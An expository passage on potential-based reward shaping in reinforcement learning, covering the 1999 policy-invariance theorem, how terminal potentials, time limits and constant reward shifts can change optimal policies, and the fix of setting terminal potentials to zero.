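# Terminal potentials, time limits and finite horizons in potential-based reward shaping

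## Reward shaping with potentials, and the ways an episode can end

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. When a task's rewards come rarely or late, designers often add their own to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. Potential-based reward shaping is one method for choosing the added rewards. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes the method and proves that it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The proof covers discounted tasks that go on forever and undiscounted tasks that always end in the same final state. But training mostly runs in episodes of limited length, after which the environment restarts, and at the end of an episode the method can reward the agent for stopping in one place rather than another.

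### A corridor with a goal

In this example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. From any of cells 1 to 4, it moves one cell left or right on each step, except that moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Cell 5 is the goal. Entering it gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

The cells are the *states* of this task and the two moves are its *actions*. They form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal model of such tasks, together with the rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another (here every move succeeds). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

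The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The *return* is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, the discounted sum of rewards. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from cell 3 to the goal receives 0 and then 1, for a return of 0.9. Walking straight to the goal from cell 1 gives a return of 0.9³ = 0.729.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and its *value function* V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows the policy. An *optimal policy* has the highest attainable value in every state. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to always go right, and its values V\* are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 1 to 4. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return for taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. In cell 3, Q\* is 0.9 for going right and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for going left. An agent that knows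 Q\* can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

The agent does not know these numbers and has to estimate them. Many algorithms do this by *bootstrapping*: after a step from s to s′ with reward r, they move the estimate for s towards r + γV(s′), using their own estimate of the next state in place of the rewards still to come. If all estimates start at 0, the estimate for cell 4 rises the first time the agent enters the goal. The estimate for cell 3 rises only when the agent next steps from 3 to 4, the estimate for cell 2 only when the agent later steps from 2 to 3, and so on back down the corridor. Until the agent first reaches the goal, it has nothing to learn from. This hardly matters with five cells, but it can make learning extremely slow in a large maze.

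### Paying for progress

Rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal is the obvious cure, but it can stop the agent from ever entering the goal. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.3 for every step to the right. From cell 4, entering the goal gives it 1.3 and then nothing more. If it instead steps back to cell 3 and forward again forever, it gets 0.3 on every second step, for a discounted sum of 0.27/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.42. The best policy under the new rewards is therefore to move back and forth between these two cells and never enter the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had the same problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* when they rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage that Klassen (2016)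 quotes in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

Both agents profit from a loop because the way back costs them nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell remove the profit by making the added reward depend on a *potential*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), usually an estimate of how promising the state is, and the *shaping reward* for a step from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

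A step to a more promising state usually has a positive shaping reward, and a step back has a negative one. In the corridor, a designer might choose potentials of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for cells 1 to 4, and 0 for the goal, where there is nothing left to earn. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 then has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14, and the step back has 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.24. The discounted total for the round trip is 0.14 − 0.9 × 0.24 = −0.076. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in a review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, that single steps of a loop can still have positive shaping rewards. However, going round the loop gains the agent nothing over the original task.

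Potentials are usually built from the distance to the goal. One of the test tasks of Ng, Harada and Russell, as Klassen presents it, is a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per step on average, so they used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. This is a rough estimate of V\*, and it happens to be exactly 0 at the goal. For a version of the grid in which the agent had to pick up flags in a fixed order, they built the potential from the number of flags already collected.

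The form is still in use. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) applies it to tasks that give a reward only at a goal, and *PGPO* (2026) uses the difference of potentials to assign credit to the individual steps of an AI agent's long task.

### The theorem of 1999

Let M be an MDP with reward R, and let M′ be the same MDP with reward R + F. If F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, then M and M′ have the same optimal policies. This property is called *policy invariance*. The theorem does not require Φ to be a good estimate, so a misleading potential can slow learning but does not change the optimal policies.

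The theorem holds under either of two sets of assumptions:

- The discount factor is below 1 and the process runs for ever. Φ also has to be bounded, which is automatic when the number of states is finite.
- There is no discounting (γ = 1), but the MDP has an absorbing state, one that the agent can never leave and in which it earns nothing more, and every policy reaches that state with probability 1 from every starting point.

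The condition on "every policy" is strict enough to exclude the corridor, where an agent that always goes left never reaches the goal. With γ = 0.9, the corridor falls under the discounted case instead, provided we treat the goal as a state the agent never leaves.

The proof is short, and it shows where an ending could cause trouble. The optimal Q-values of M satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

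Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states s′ and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) to the reward and take it away again from the value of the next state:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped process M′, with Q\* − Φ in place of the Q-values. So the optimal Q-values of M′ are those of M minus Φ(s). Within a state, the same amount is subtracted from every action's Q-value, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

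The same relation holds for the value function of any policy, optimal or not:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value V\* of going right | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Potential Φ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shaped value V\* − Φ | 0.729 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Adding up the rewards directly gives the same figures. From cell 3, the shaped agent receives 0.14 for the step to cell 4 and then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for entering the goal, for a discounted return of 0.14 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5. Because the identity holds for all policies, shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, as Klassen notes. The identity also shows why an estimate of V\* makes a good potential. If Φ were equal to V\*, the shaped reward would be exactly 0 for each step to the right and negative for each step to the left, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead.

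In the undiscounted case, the identity also requires Φ to be 0 in the absorbing state. The theorem still holds in this case without that condition, because all policies end in the absorbing state, so a non-zero potential there adds the same constant to every policy's return.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the rewards by a positive factor, the potential form is the only transformation that is safe without further assumptions about the MDP. For any other transformation, there are tasks in which a policy that is suboptimal under the original rewards becomes optimal under the new ones. Bahrpeyma cautions that this does not rule out all other added rewards, which can be safe when one knows more about the task or restricts the rewards further.

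Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that two Q-learning agents make the same updates from the same experience if one receives shaping rewards and the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to each entry in its table of estimated Q-values. The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values within a state, as nearly all the usual rules do. The equivalence does not carry over to neural networks without further argument.

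### Three ways for an episode to end

An episode of N steps runs from a state s₀ to a state s_N, and it can end there for different reasons.

A *terminal state*, such as the goal of the corridor, a crash or checkmate, ends the task itself. No further reward is possible, so learning and planning algorithms have to count its value as 0, as Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. In theoretical work, one usually treats the terminal state as an absorbing state with zero reward, so that the return can still be defined as an infinite sum.

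A *fixed horizon* ends the task after a set number of steps, wherever the agent is. If the corridor task allows only three moves, an agent that starts in cell 1 can no longer reach the goal. The value of cell 3 is 0.9 with at least two moves left and 0 with one, so the cell number alone no longer fully describes the state. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the agent's input in such tasks should include the time remaining, and they call an agent with this input time-aware.

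A *training time limit*, also called a truncation or timeout, is a cut-off that the programmer imposes only to reset the environment, for instance so that the agent sees more varied situations. The task would have continued, and an agent cut off in cell 4 was still one step from a reward of 1, so a learner that bootstraps should still count the value of cell 4. Pardo and colleagues describe it as a common mistake to treat such a cut-off as the end of the task.

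A fixed horizon and a training time limit can look the same in a training log, since in both cases the episode stops at step N in some arbitrary state. They differ in what the designer wants the policy to be good at. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used library of training environments, illustrates this with a car race. If the race ends after a certain number of laps, a car loses nothing by driving in a way that would make it crash just beyond the finishing line. If only training stops there, the agent should drive as though the race continued, even though it earns less reward within those laps.

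Gymnasium has separate signals for *termination*, which depends on the state, and *truncation*, which depends on the time; its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate them. A fixed horizon fits neither definition well, because the clock ends the episode, as in truncation, but no reward lies beyond it, as in termination. The designer has to decide which treatment is right. Many environments combine several endings. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), an episode can end at the goal, in lava or at step 324.

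All of these endings affect the same step of the proof. In the Bellman equation, shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward and subtracts it from the discounted value of the next state. If the episode stops at s′ and the learner counts nothing after it, the added γΦ(s′) stays in the return. The 1999 paper did not deal with this. According to Grześ, it required shaping rewards to be zero for steps *from* a goal state when γ = 1, but did not consider the goal's potential, which enters the reward for the step *into* it. Since most training runs in episodes, anyone who relies on the theorem has to check what potential the code uses for s′ on the last step, and whether the agent's choices can affect it.

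## How the shaping rewards of an episode add up, and when the remainder changes the best policy

When one adds up the shaping rewards of an episode, nearly everything cancels. What remains depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of steps between them. Take an episode of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted shaping rewards are:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
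- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Arriving at s₁ adds γΦ(s₁) to the total, and leaving s₁ subtracts the same amount. The γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, so the total is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). This cancellation is why the formula for F includes γ. With F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), arriving at s₁ would add Φ(s₁) but leaving would subtract only γΦ(s₁), so (1 − γ)Φ(s₁) would remain.

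Grześ does the same calculation for N steps. Split the sum into arrivals and departures:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)], for t from 0 to N − 1

= [γΦ(s₁) + … + γ^{N−1}Φ(s_{N−1}) + γ^N Φ(s_N)] − [Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + … + γ^{N−1}Φ(s_{N−1})]

= γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If U is the return of an episode without shaping, the shaped return is

U′ = U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

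In the corridor, where the goal has potential 0, the walk from cell 3 to the goal has shaping rewards of 0.14 and −0.6. Their discounted total is 0.14 − 0.54 = −0.4, which is −Φ(s₀). If the designer had instead continued the series 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and given the goal 0.8, the last shaping reward would be 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12, and the total would be 0.14 + 0.108 = 0.248. The difference of 0.648 is the end-state term, 0.9² × 0.8.

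The agent cannot influence −Φ(s₀), because s₀ is set before it acts. It can influence both factors of γ^N Φ(s_N), because its actions help determine which state the episode ends in and often how soon it ends. It has no such influence in either setting of the 1999 theorem. In the undiscounted setting, every policy ends in the same absorbing state. In the discounted setting, the process never ends, so γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks towards 0 as N grows, because Φ is bounded.

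One might hope that long episodes make the term negligible in practice. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, γ^N is about 0.00004. But an optimal policy has to be best from every state that the agent gets to, and not just from the start. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore work out the sum from an arbitrary step t onwards:

γ^{N−t} Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_t).

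The exponent is now the number of steps remaining. At the last decision of the episode it is 1, so the final state the agent chooses adds γΦ(s_N) to the return, which is almost its full potential. The term can therefore change what the agent should do near the end, even when it hardly affects the return from the start.

### Two goals

Grześ shows the problem with a single decision. From a state with potential 0, the agent can go to either of two goals that end the episode. Goal g₁ has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and goal g₂ has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10.

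| Goal | Reward | Potential | Shaped reward | Shaped reward at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1000 | 1000γ | 990 |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ | 109.9 |

The worthless goal gives the higher shaped return if 1000γ > 100 + 10γ, which means γ > 10/99, or about 0.101. Discount factors used in practice are far higher than that.

The worse goal in this example has a hundred times the potential of the better one. Such potentials are perverse, but policy invariance is supposed to cover them too, and much smaller gaps can also change the best policy. With both goals one step away, the best policy goes to g₁ whenever γ[Φ(g₁) − Φ(g₂)] is larger than the difference in reward. At γ = 0.99, a gap of a little over 101 overturns a reward difference of 100, and a gap of 1.02 overturns a reward difference of 1. Below these gaps the term remains, but the best policy stays the same.

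This gap does not arise if the potential is built from the distance to the nearest goal and episodes end only at goals, because the potential is then 0 at every end state. A potential learned from data is not guaranteed to be 0 at goals, and Grześ notes that in many cases Φ will be non-zero everywhere. If episodes also stop after a fixed number of steps, any state the agent can be in at that moment counts as an end state in the formula.

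### What the end-state term has to satisfy

Averaging the telescoping sum over all the episodes that a policy can produce from a state s gives the policy's shaped value:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) + E[γ^n Φ(s_N)],

where n is the number of steps from s to the end. If the last average is the same for every policy, shaping adds the same number to the value of every policy in s, and their ranking does not change. This has to hold in every state (and at every time, if time matters to the task).

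The condition applies to the term's average, so the term may vary between episodes as long as the agent's policy doesn't affect that average. Suppose an outside event ends the episode with probability 0.01 on each step, whatever the agent does, and all end states have the same potential. The term then differs between short and long episodes, but its average is the same for every policy, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

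Forbes and colleagues prove a more general version in which Φ may depend on anything that has happened so far, not just the current state. They show that shaping preserves the optimal policies if the expected value of γ^{N−t}Φ_N − Φ_t does not depend on the action at step t. Both terms may depend on the action as long as the dependence cancels. With an ordinary potential, the current state fixes Φ_t, so only the end-state term can depend on the action.

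The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-goal example with potentials of 50 and 10, the term depends on the agent's choice, yet g₂ remains the better goal. Relying on this requires knowing the rewards and potentials well enough to check, and a general guarantee is useful largely because it makes that check unnecessary.

This condition is also weaker than the rule many papers give. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* states only one requirement for finite episodes, that the potential of all terminal states "must be zero". Bahrpeyma more precisely requires that the end-state term not depend on the agent's actions, and describes setting the potential to zero as one standard way to ensure this. Other choices also work, depending on the discount factor and whether all episodes have the same length.

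| Potential in the end states | End-state term | Can the agent affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in all of them | 0 | No |
| The same constant C, with γ = 1 | C | No, provided every policy ends |
| The same constant C, with γ < 1 and all episodes N steps long | γ^N C | No |
| The same constant C, with γ < 1 and varying lengths | γ^N C | Yes, through N |
| Different values | γ^N Φ(s_N) | Usually, through s_N and perhaps N |

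The proviso in the second row matters in an undiscounted version of the corridor, where an agent that keeps walking into the left wall never ends the episode and so never receives C. If C is −2, this agent does better than one that enters the goal, because the goal's reward of 1 doesn't make up for the −2.

### A constant potential and an early exit

The fourth row is the most likely to mislead. Giving all end states the same potential looks neutral because it stops the agent from favouring one end state over another for its potential, but it also gives the agent a reason to end the episode earlier or later.

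Suppose every terminal state has a potential of 10 and γ is 0.99. The agent can leave on step 10 through an exit that gives no reward, or continue to a goal that gives a reward of 10 on step 100. The −Φ(s₀) term is the same for both routes, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Route | Discounted reward | End-state term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit at step 10 | 0 | 10 × 0.99¹⁰ = 9.04 | 9.04 |
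| Goal at step 100 | 10 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 3.70 | 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 3.66 | 7.36 |

Without shaping, the goal is worth 3.70 and the exit is worth nothing. A terminal potential of 10 makes the exit better, because the agent receives the 10 either way and receives it earlier by taking the exit. The goal remains the better choice if the potential is below about 6.9.

A negative constant has the opposite effect, because it is better to delay a penalty. If the constant is below −10/γ, or about −10.1, the penalty for entering the goal outweighs the goal's reward of 10, and wandering forever is better than taking either route. This can also happen with a single goal. In the corridor, where the goal's reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, the best policy never enters the goal if the goal's potential is below about −1.11.

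Mixing end states with and without a potential causes a similar problem. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the potential is 0 at the goal and in lava, but a state in which time runs out keeps its usual potential. The paper works out the effect of adding a constant c to the potentials of all non-terminal states. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards falls by c for an episode that ends in the goal or in lava, but by only c(1 − γ^T) for one that runs out of time after T steps. If c is positive and the return stops at the time limit, the change therefore favours running out of time by cγ^T. With γ = 0.99 and that task's limit of 324 steps, this advantage is about 0.04c as seen from the start, and it grows to nearly c by the last step.

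### Adding the same number to every reward

A constant end potential is closely related to the much more common practice of adding a constant to every reward. If Φ equals C in all states, including end states, every step has the shaping reward γC − C = −(1 − γ)C. In the example with the exit, this subtracts 0.1 from the reward at each step, which may well lead the agent to leave early.

Conversely, Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). This is safe only if the potential is 0 in terminal states or one of the other safe cases applies. They say that an earlier paper on reward shifts missed this condition, so its method can change the optimal policy in tasks with terminal states.

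The earlier paper, *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022), shows that adding a constant b to all rewards has the same effect on learning as starting from different Q-values. A negative b makes untried actions look good by comparison, which encourages exploration. A positive b makes them look bad, which helps when an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The paper's first remark is that the shift does not change the optimal policy, because it adds b/(1 − γ) to every Q-value.

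That number is the sum b + γb + γ²b + … over infinitely many steps. If the episode ends after n more steps, the sum stops early and is only

b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

The missing part, γⁿb/(1 − γ), depends on n, and therefore on what the agent does. It is the end-state term again, with the potential b/(γ − 1). Sun and colleagues do not discuss terminal states at this point. In the pseudocode for their continuous-control method, the learning target is the shifted reward plus the estimated value of the next state, even when that state is terminal. So Müller and Kudenko are right that the condition is missing.

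It is less clear how much this affected the experiments. Sun and colleagues support the remark with a maze in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner, and a negative shift speeds up learning without harming the result. But a penalty on every step favours the shortest path to the goal, which is already the best policy, so this maze could not have exposed the problem. In their experiments with recorded data, they added between 1 and 50 to every reward of simulated hopping and walking robots. A fall normally ends the episode in these simulators, and if the learner treats the fall as an end, a positive shift also rewards the robot for staying upright. Some of the improvement might come from this rather than from more cautious value estimates.

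Shifting every reward by a constant can reverse the best policy, as in Cart Pole, one of the tasks that Müller and Kudenko use. The agent moves a cart to balance a pole and gets a reward of 1 per step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its range. Adding −2 to every reward makes the reward per step −1, so the best policy is then to drop the pole as fast as possible.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the opposite example of a grid where each step earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Changing the −1 to +1 makes avoiding the goal the best policy. They also note that a constant shift in reward is harmless if all possible trajectories from any given state have the same length. Without discounting, a shift of c per step adds c times the trajectory's length to the return, so with equal lengths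 it adds the same amount to all trajectories from the same state.

With γ = 1, a constant potential C gives a shaping reward of C − C = 0 on every step, so it is safe even if episode lengths vary, as the second row of the table above shows. No constant potential can therefore produce a reward shift, and the formula c/(γ − 1) would divide by zero. An undiscounted reward shift is not potential-based shaping, and it is safe only if all episodes have equal length.

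Knox and colleagues encounter this problem in practice, with agents that learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. The usual model assumes that people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. If both stretches have the same length, adding a constant to the reward function changes both totals equally, so the choices contain no information about the constant. Yet in a task whose episodes can end early, the constant determines whether the agent tries to finish or to keep going. In their episodic grid worlds, the usual model performed catastrophically without a makeshift fix. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers in the area so often force all episodes to the same length.

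Researchers in adversarial imitation learning found the same effect. In this method, a second network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent's reward is computed from that network's output. Depending on the formula, the reward may be positive on every step, which tends to make the agent prolong the episode, or negative on every step, which tends to make the agent end it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias, respectively.

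*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) removes this bias by having the agent enter an absorbing state when the episode ends and keep receiving a learned reward r_a there, which adds γr_a/(1 − γ) to the last reward of the episode. If a constant shift b also continued in the absorbing state, it would supply the missing part of the sum, and the shift would add b/(1 − γ) to every Q-value, as Sun and colleagues assumed. In practice, adding γr_a/(1 − γ) directly to the last reward was much less stable than having the agent learn the value of the absorbing state step by step.

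### A proof by counting visits

Grześ also derives the end-state term without following any single episode, by treating the search for a good policy as a linear programme. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum subject to constraints on other weighted sums. The variables here are the visit counts λ(s, a), the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the expected reward for taking a in s. The constraints ensure that the agent leaves a state only as often as it has arrived or started there.

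In a discounted task that never ends, each visit counts less the later it comes, and the constraint for a state s′ is

departures from s′ = μ(s′) + γ × arrivals at s′,

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the objective for each arrival at s′ and takes away Φ(s′) for each departure. By the constraint, the two nearly cancel and leave −μ(s′)Φ(s′). Over all states, shaping therefore changes the objective by −Σ μ(s′)Φ(s′). No visit count appears in this expression, so nothing the agent does can change it.

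For episodic tasks, Grześ sets γ to 1 and lets the agent start in s₀ and stop in one of a set G of goal states. Arrivals and departures still cancel in ordinary states. But the agent never departs from a goal, so nothing cancels the potential of the goal it arrives at. The contribution of shaping is

Σ_{g∈G} Φ(g) [ Σ_{s∉G} Σ_a λ(s, a) T(s, a, g) ],

where T(s, a, g) is the probability that action a leads from s to g. The part in brackets is the expected number of arrivals at g. Since the agent arrives at a goal only once per episode, this is just the probability of ending there. (The expression should also contain −Φ(s₀), because the agent leaves the start state once more often than it arrives there. Grześ omits this, but it is a constant and doesn't affect the argument.)

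This expression still contains the visit counts, so the optimisation can raise the objective by steering the agent towards goals with a high potential. In the two-goal example with γ = 1, let p be the probability that the agent picks g₁. The task contributes 100(1 − p) and shaping contributes 1000p + 10(1 − p), for a total of 110 + 890p. This total is highest at p = 1, where the agent always picks g₁, the wrong goal.

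The same expression shows that, without discounting, giving every goal the same potential C is safe. The probabilities of ending in the various goals add up to 1, so shaping contributes C whatever the agent does. According to Grześ, this is the only non-zero choice that cannot alter the policy. Discounting weights each arrival by γ^N, so the total is the average of γ^N instead of 1. This average depends on how quickly the agent finishes, which is the problem with the early exit.

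An advantage of this proof is that it needs no specially constructed MDPs, unlike earlier proofs that only the potential form is always safe. The objective shows which part of the added reward the agent can influence.

### Two agents and a new equilibrium

When several agents learn at once, there may be no single best policy to preserve, so the usual aim is to preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria, even if each agent has its own potential function. Devlin and Kudenko had independently shown this in 2011 for agents that share a potential function. According to Grześ, the 2011 paper did not consider the potential of terminal states, and the 2014 paper mentioned a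 requirement on it but did not justify it.

Grześ tests the result on a small coordination game that Devlin and Kudenko had used. Two agents start in state x₁ and choose between actions a and b at the same time. On the first step, only the first agent's choice affects the next state, which is x₂ after a and x₃ after b. From x₃, the game always moves to x₆, worth 9 to both agents. From x₂, it moves to x₄, worth 10, if the agents choose the same action, and to x₅, worth −10, if they choose different ones. The episode ends after these two steps.

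In the original game, the agents can settle on x₄ or x₆, but not on x₅, because the first agent could always do better by going to x₃. Grześ then gives x₅ a large potential M and every other state a potential of 0. Ending in x₅ is now worth −10 + γM on the second step, and if M is large enough, choosing different actions in x₂ becomes a new Nash equilibrium.

If the agents receive each reward on entering the state, neither has a reason to switch to x₄ once −10 + γM exceeds 10, which means M > 20/γ, or about 20.2 for γ = 0.99. Both of the original equilibria also disappear above this threshold. Agents heading for x₄ can each gain by switching to the other action in x₂. If they are heading for x₆, the first agent can gain by going to x₂ instead and choosing whichever action the second agent does not. Every episode of this game lasts exactly two steps, so giving x₄, x₅ and x₆ the same potential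 would have been harmless, however large it was.

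## Setting the terminal potential to zero, and near misses that do not work

The standard remedy removes the end-state term by making it zero. When a step ends the task, the code counts the potential of the state it leads to as 0, whatever number the potential function would give there. The last shaping reward is then

F = γ × 0 − Φ(s_{N−1}) = −Φ(s_{N−1}).

The shaping rewards of the earlier steps add up to γ^{N−1}Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s₀), by the same cancellation as before. The last shaping reward is discounted by γ^{N−1}, so it contributes −γ^{N−1}Φ(s_{N−1}). The total is therefore −Φ(s₀) for every episode, however long it lasts and wherever it ends. Every policy's value in a state s changes by −Φ(s), so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

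Grześ explains the rule as restoring a balance. If the potential rose during the episode, the agent has collected mostly positive shaping rewards, and a negative one on the last step cancels them. If the potential fell, the last shaping reward is positive and makes up for the losses. An agent may pass through a state in one episode and stop there in another, and Φ needs to be 0 only in the episode that stops there.

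In code, the rule takes one extra condition:

```
s = env.reset()
phi_s = potential(s)
ended = False
while not ended:
    a = agent.choose(s)
    s_next, r, terminated, truncated = env.step(a)
    if terminated:
        phi_next = 0
    else:
        phi_next = potential(s_next)
    F = gamma * phi_next - phi_s
    agent.learn(s, a, r + F, s_next, terminated)
    s, phi_s = s_next, phi_next
    ended = terminated or truncated
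```

The condition tests `terminated` alone, because a time limit imposed only for training does not end the task. Before version 0.26, OpenAI Gym had a single flag, `done`, for both cases, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

### Dropping the last shaping reward

An alternative is to leave the last step unshaped, so that the agent gets only the task's own reward for entering a goal. Grześ (2010) proposed this in *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis* as the first of two fixes for the two-goal example, and expected it to keep all the properties of potential-based shaping.

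It does fix that example. Both goals are one step from the same state, so if neither step has a shaping reward, the agent compares the goals by their rewards alone. In longer episodes, however, the agent keeps whatever shaping rewards it collected on the way. These add up to

γ^{N−1}Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s₀),

and no later reward cancels the first term. The agent's choices now matter through the second-to-last state instead of the last one. Grześ withdrew the proposal in 2017 for this reason: the potentials that caused trouble at the goals can cause the same trouble one step earlier.

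Suppose the agent starts in a state with potential 0 and can take either of two routes, each two steps long. One leads through state A, with potential 1000, to a goal with reward 0. The other leads through state B, with potential 10, to a goal with reward 100. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| | Through A | Through B |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| Last shaping reward dropped | 900 + 0 = 900 | 9 + 0.9 × 100 = 99 |
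| Terminal potential of 0 | 900 − 0.9 × 1000 = 0 | 9 + 0.9 × (100 − 10) = 90 |

An agent trained without the last shaping reward goes through A to the worthless goal. Setting the terminal potential to zero gives the same returns as no shaping, because the starting state has potential 0.

Dropping the last shaping reward can change the best policy even when the potential already satisfies the zero rule. In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of cells to the goal, so that cell 4 has potential −1 and the goal has 0. The step into the goal then has a shaping reward of 0 − (−1) = 1. If that reward is dropped, a remainder of −γ^{N−1} cancels the discounted goal reward of γ^{N−1}, and entering the goal is no better than wandering forever. If the designer also doubles all the potentials, wandering forever becomes the best policy.

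This agrees with the threshold found earlier for the corridor. A last shaping reward of 0 means γΦ(s_N) = Φ(s_{N−1}), so dropping that reward has the same effect as giving the goal a potential of Φ(s_{N−1})/γ. Here that is −1/0.9, or about −1.11, the value below which the best policy never enters the goal.

The other fix in the 2010 thesis leaves the shaping reward alone and changes the value that the learner stores for a goal g. Instead of 0, this value is −Φ(g). A learner that bootstraps then moves its estimate for the step into g towards

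R + γΦ(g) − Φ(s) + γ × (−Φ(g)) = R − Φ(s),

which is exactly what the zero rule gives. Grześ thought that this worked only for γ = 1, and calculated that the two-goal example would still go wrong for γ below 89/99, or about 0.9. But that figure comes out only if the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ, a variant that the thesis tests just before. A remainder of (1 − γ)Φ(g) then survives, and it favours the worthless goal if 1000(1 − γ) is more than 100 + 10(1 − γ). With the standard formula, the cancellation works for any discount factor.

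Setting the terminal potential to zero is still more dependable than correcting the goal's stored value. A learner that averages the returns of complete episodes never uses that stored value, and a bootstrapping learner that sets the next state's value to 0 whenever an episode terminates would overwrite the correction.

### What the 1999 paper required of goal states

For γ = 1, the 1999 paper requires steps *out of* a goal to have a shaping reward of zero. According to Grześ, this condition is too weak because it allows the goal to have any potential. If the agent stayed in a goal g for another step, the shaping reward would be Φ(g) − Φ(g) = 0, whether Φ(g) is 0 or 1000.

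This does not contradict the theorem, which allows only one absorbing state when γ = 1. With γ < 1, the process goes on after the agent reaches a goal, and each further step there has a shaping reward of γΦ(g) − Φ(g) = −(1 − γ)Φ(g). From step N onwards, the discounted sum of these rewards is

−γ^N(1 − γ)Φ(g)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = −γ^N Φ(g),

which cancels the end-state term. For the goal with potential 1000 and γ = 0.99, the agent gains 990 on arrival and then loses 10 on every step for ever, for a discounted total of −990.

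An implementation that stops the episode at the goal gives the agent the 990 but never applies the losses that follow. The zero rule avoids this by never giving the 990. Almost nobody simulates the absorbing state forever, but a designer who does can leave its potential unchanged.

### Lunar Lander

A popular benchmark has a reward that looks very much like shaping with the last step dropped. In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to bring it down on a landing pad. The source file that Oleg Klimov wrote for OpenAI Gym, *lunar_lander.py*, computes a progress score for each state:

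L(s) = −100 × distance to the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × |tilt| + 10 for each leg on the ground.

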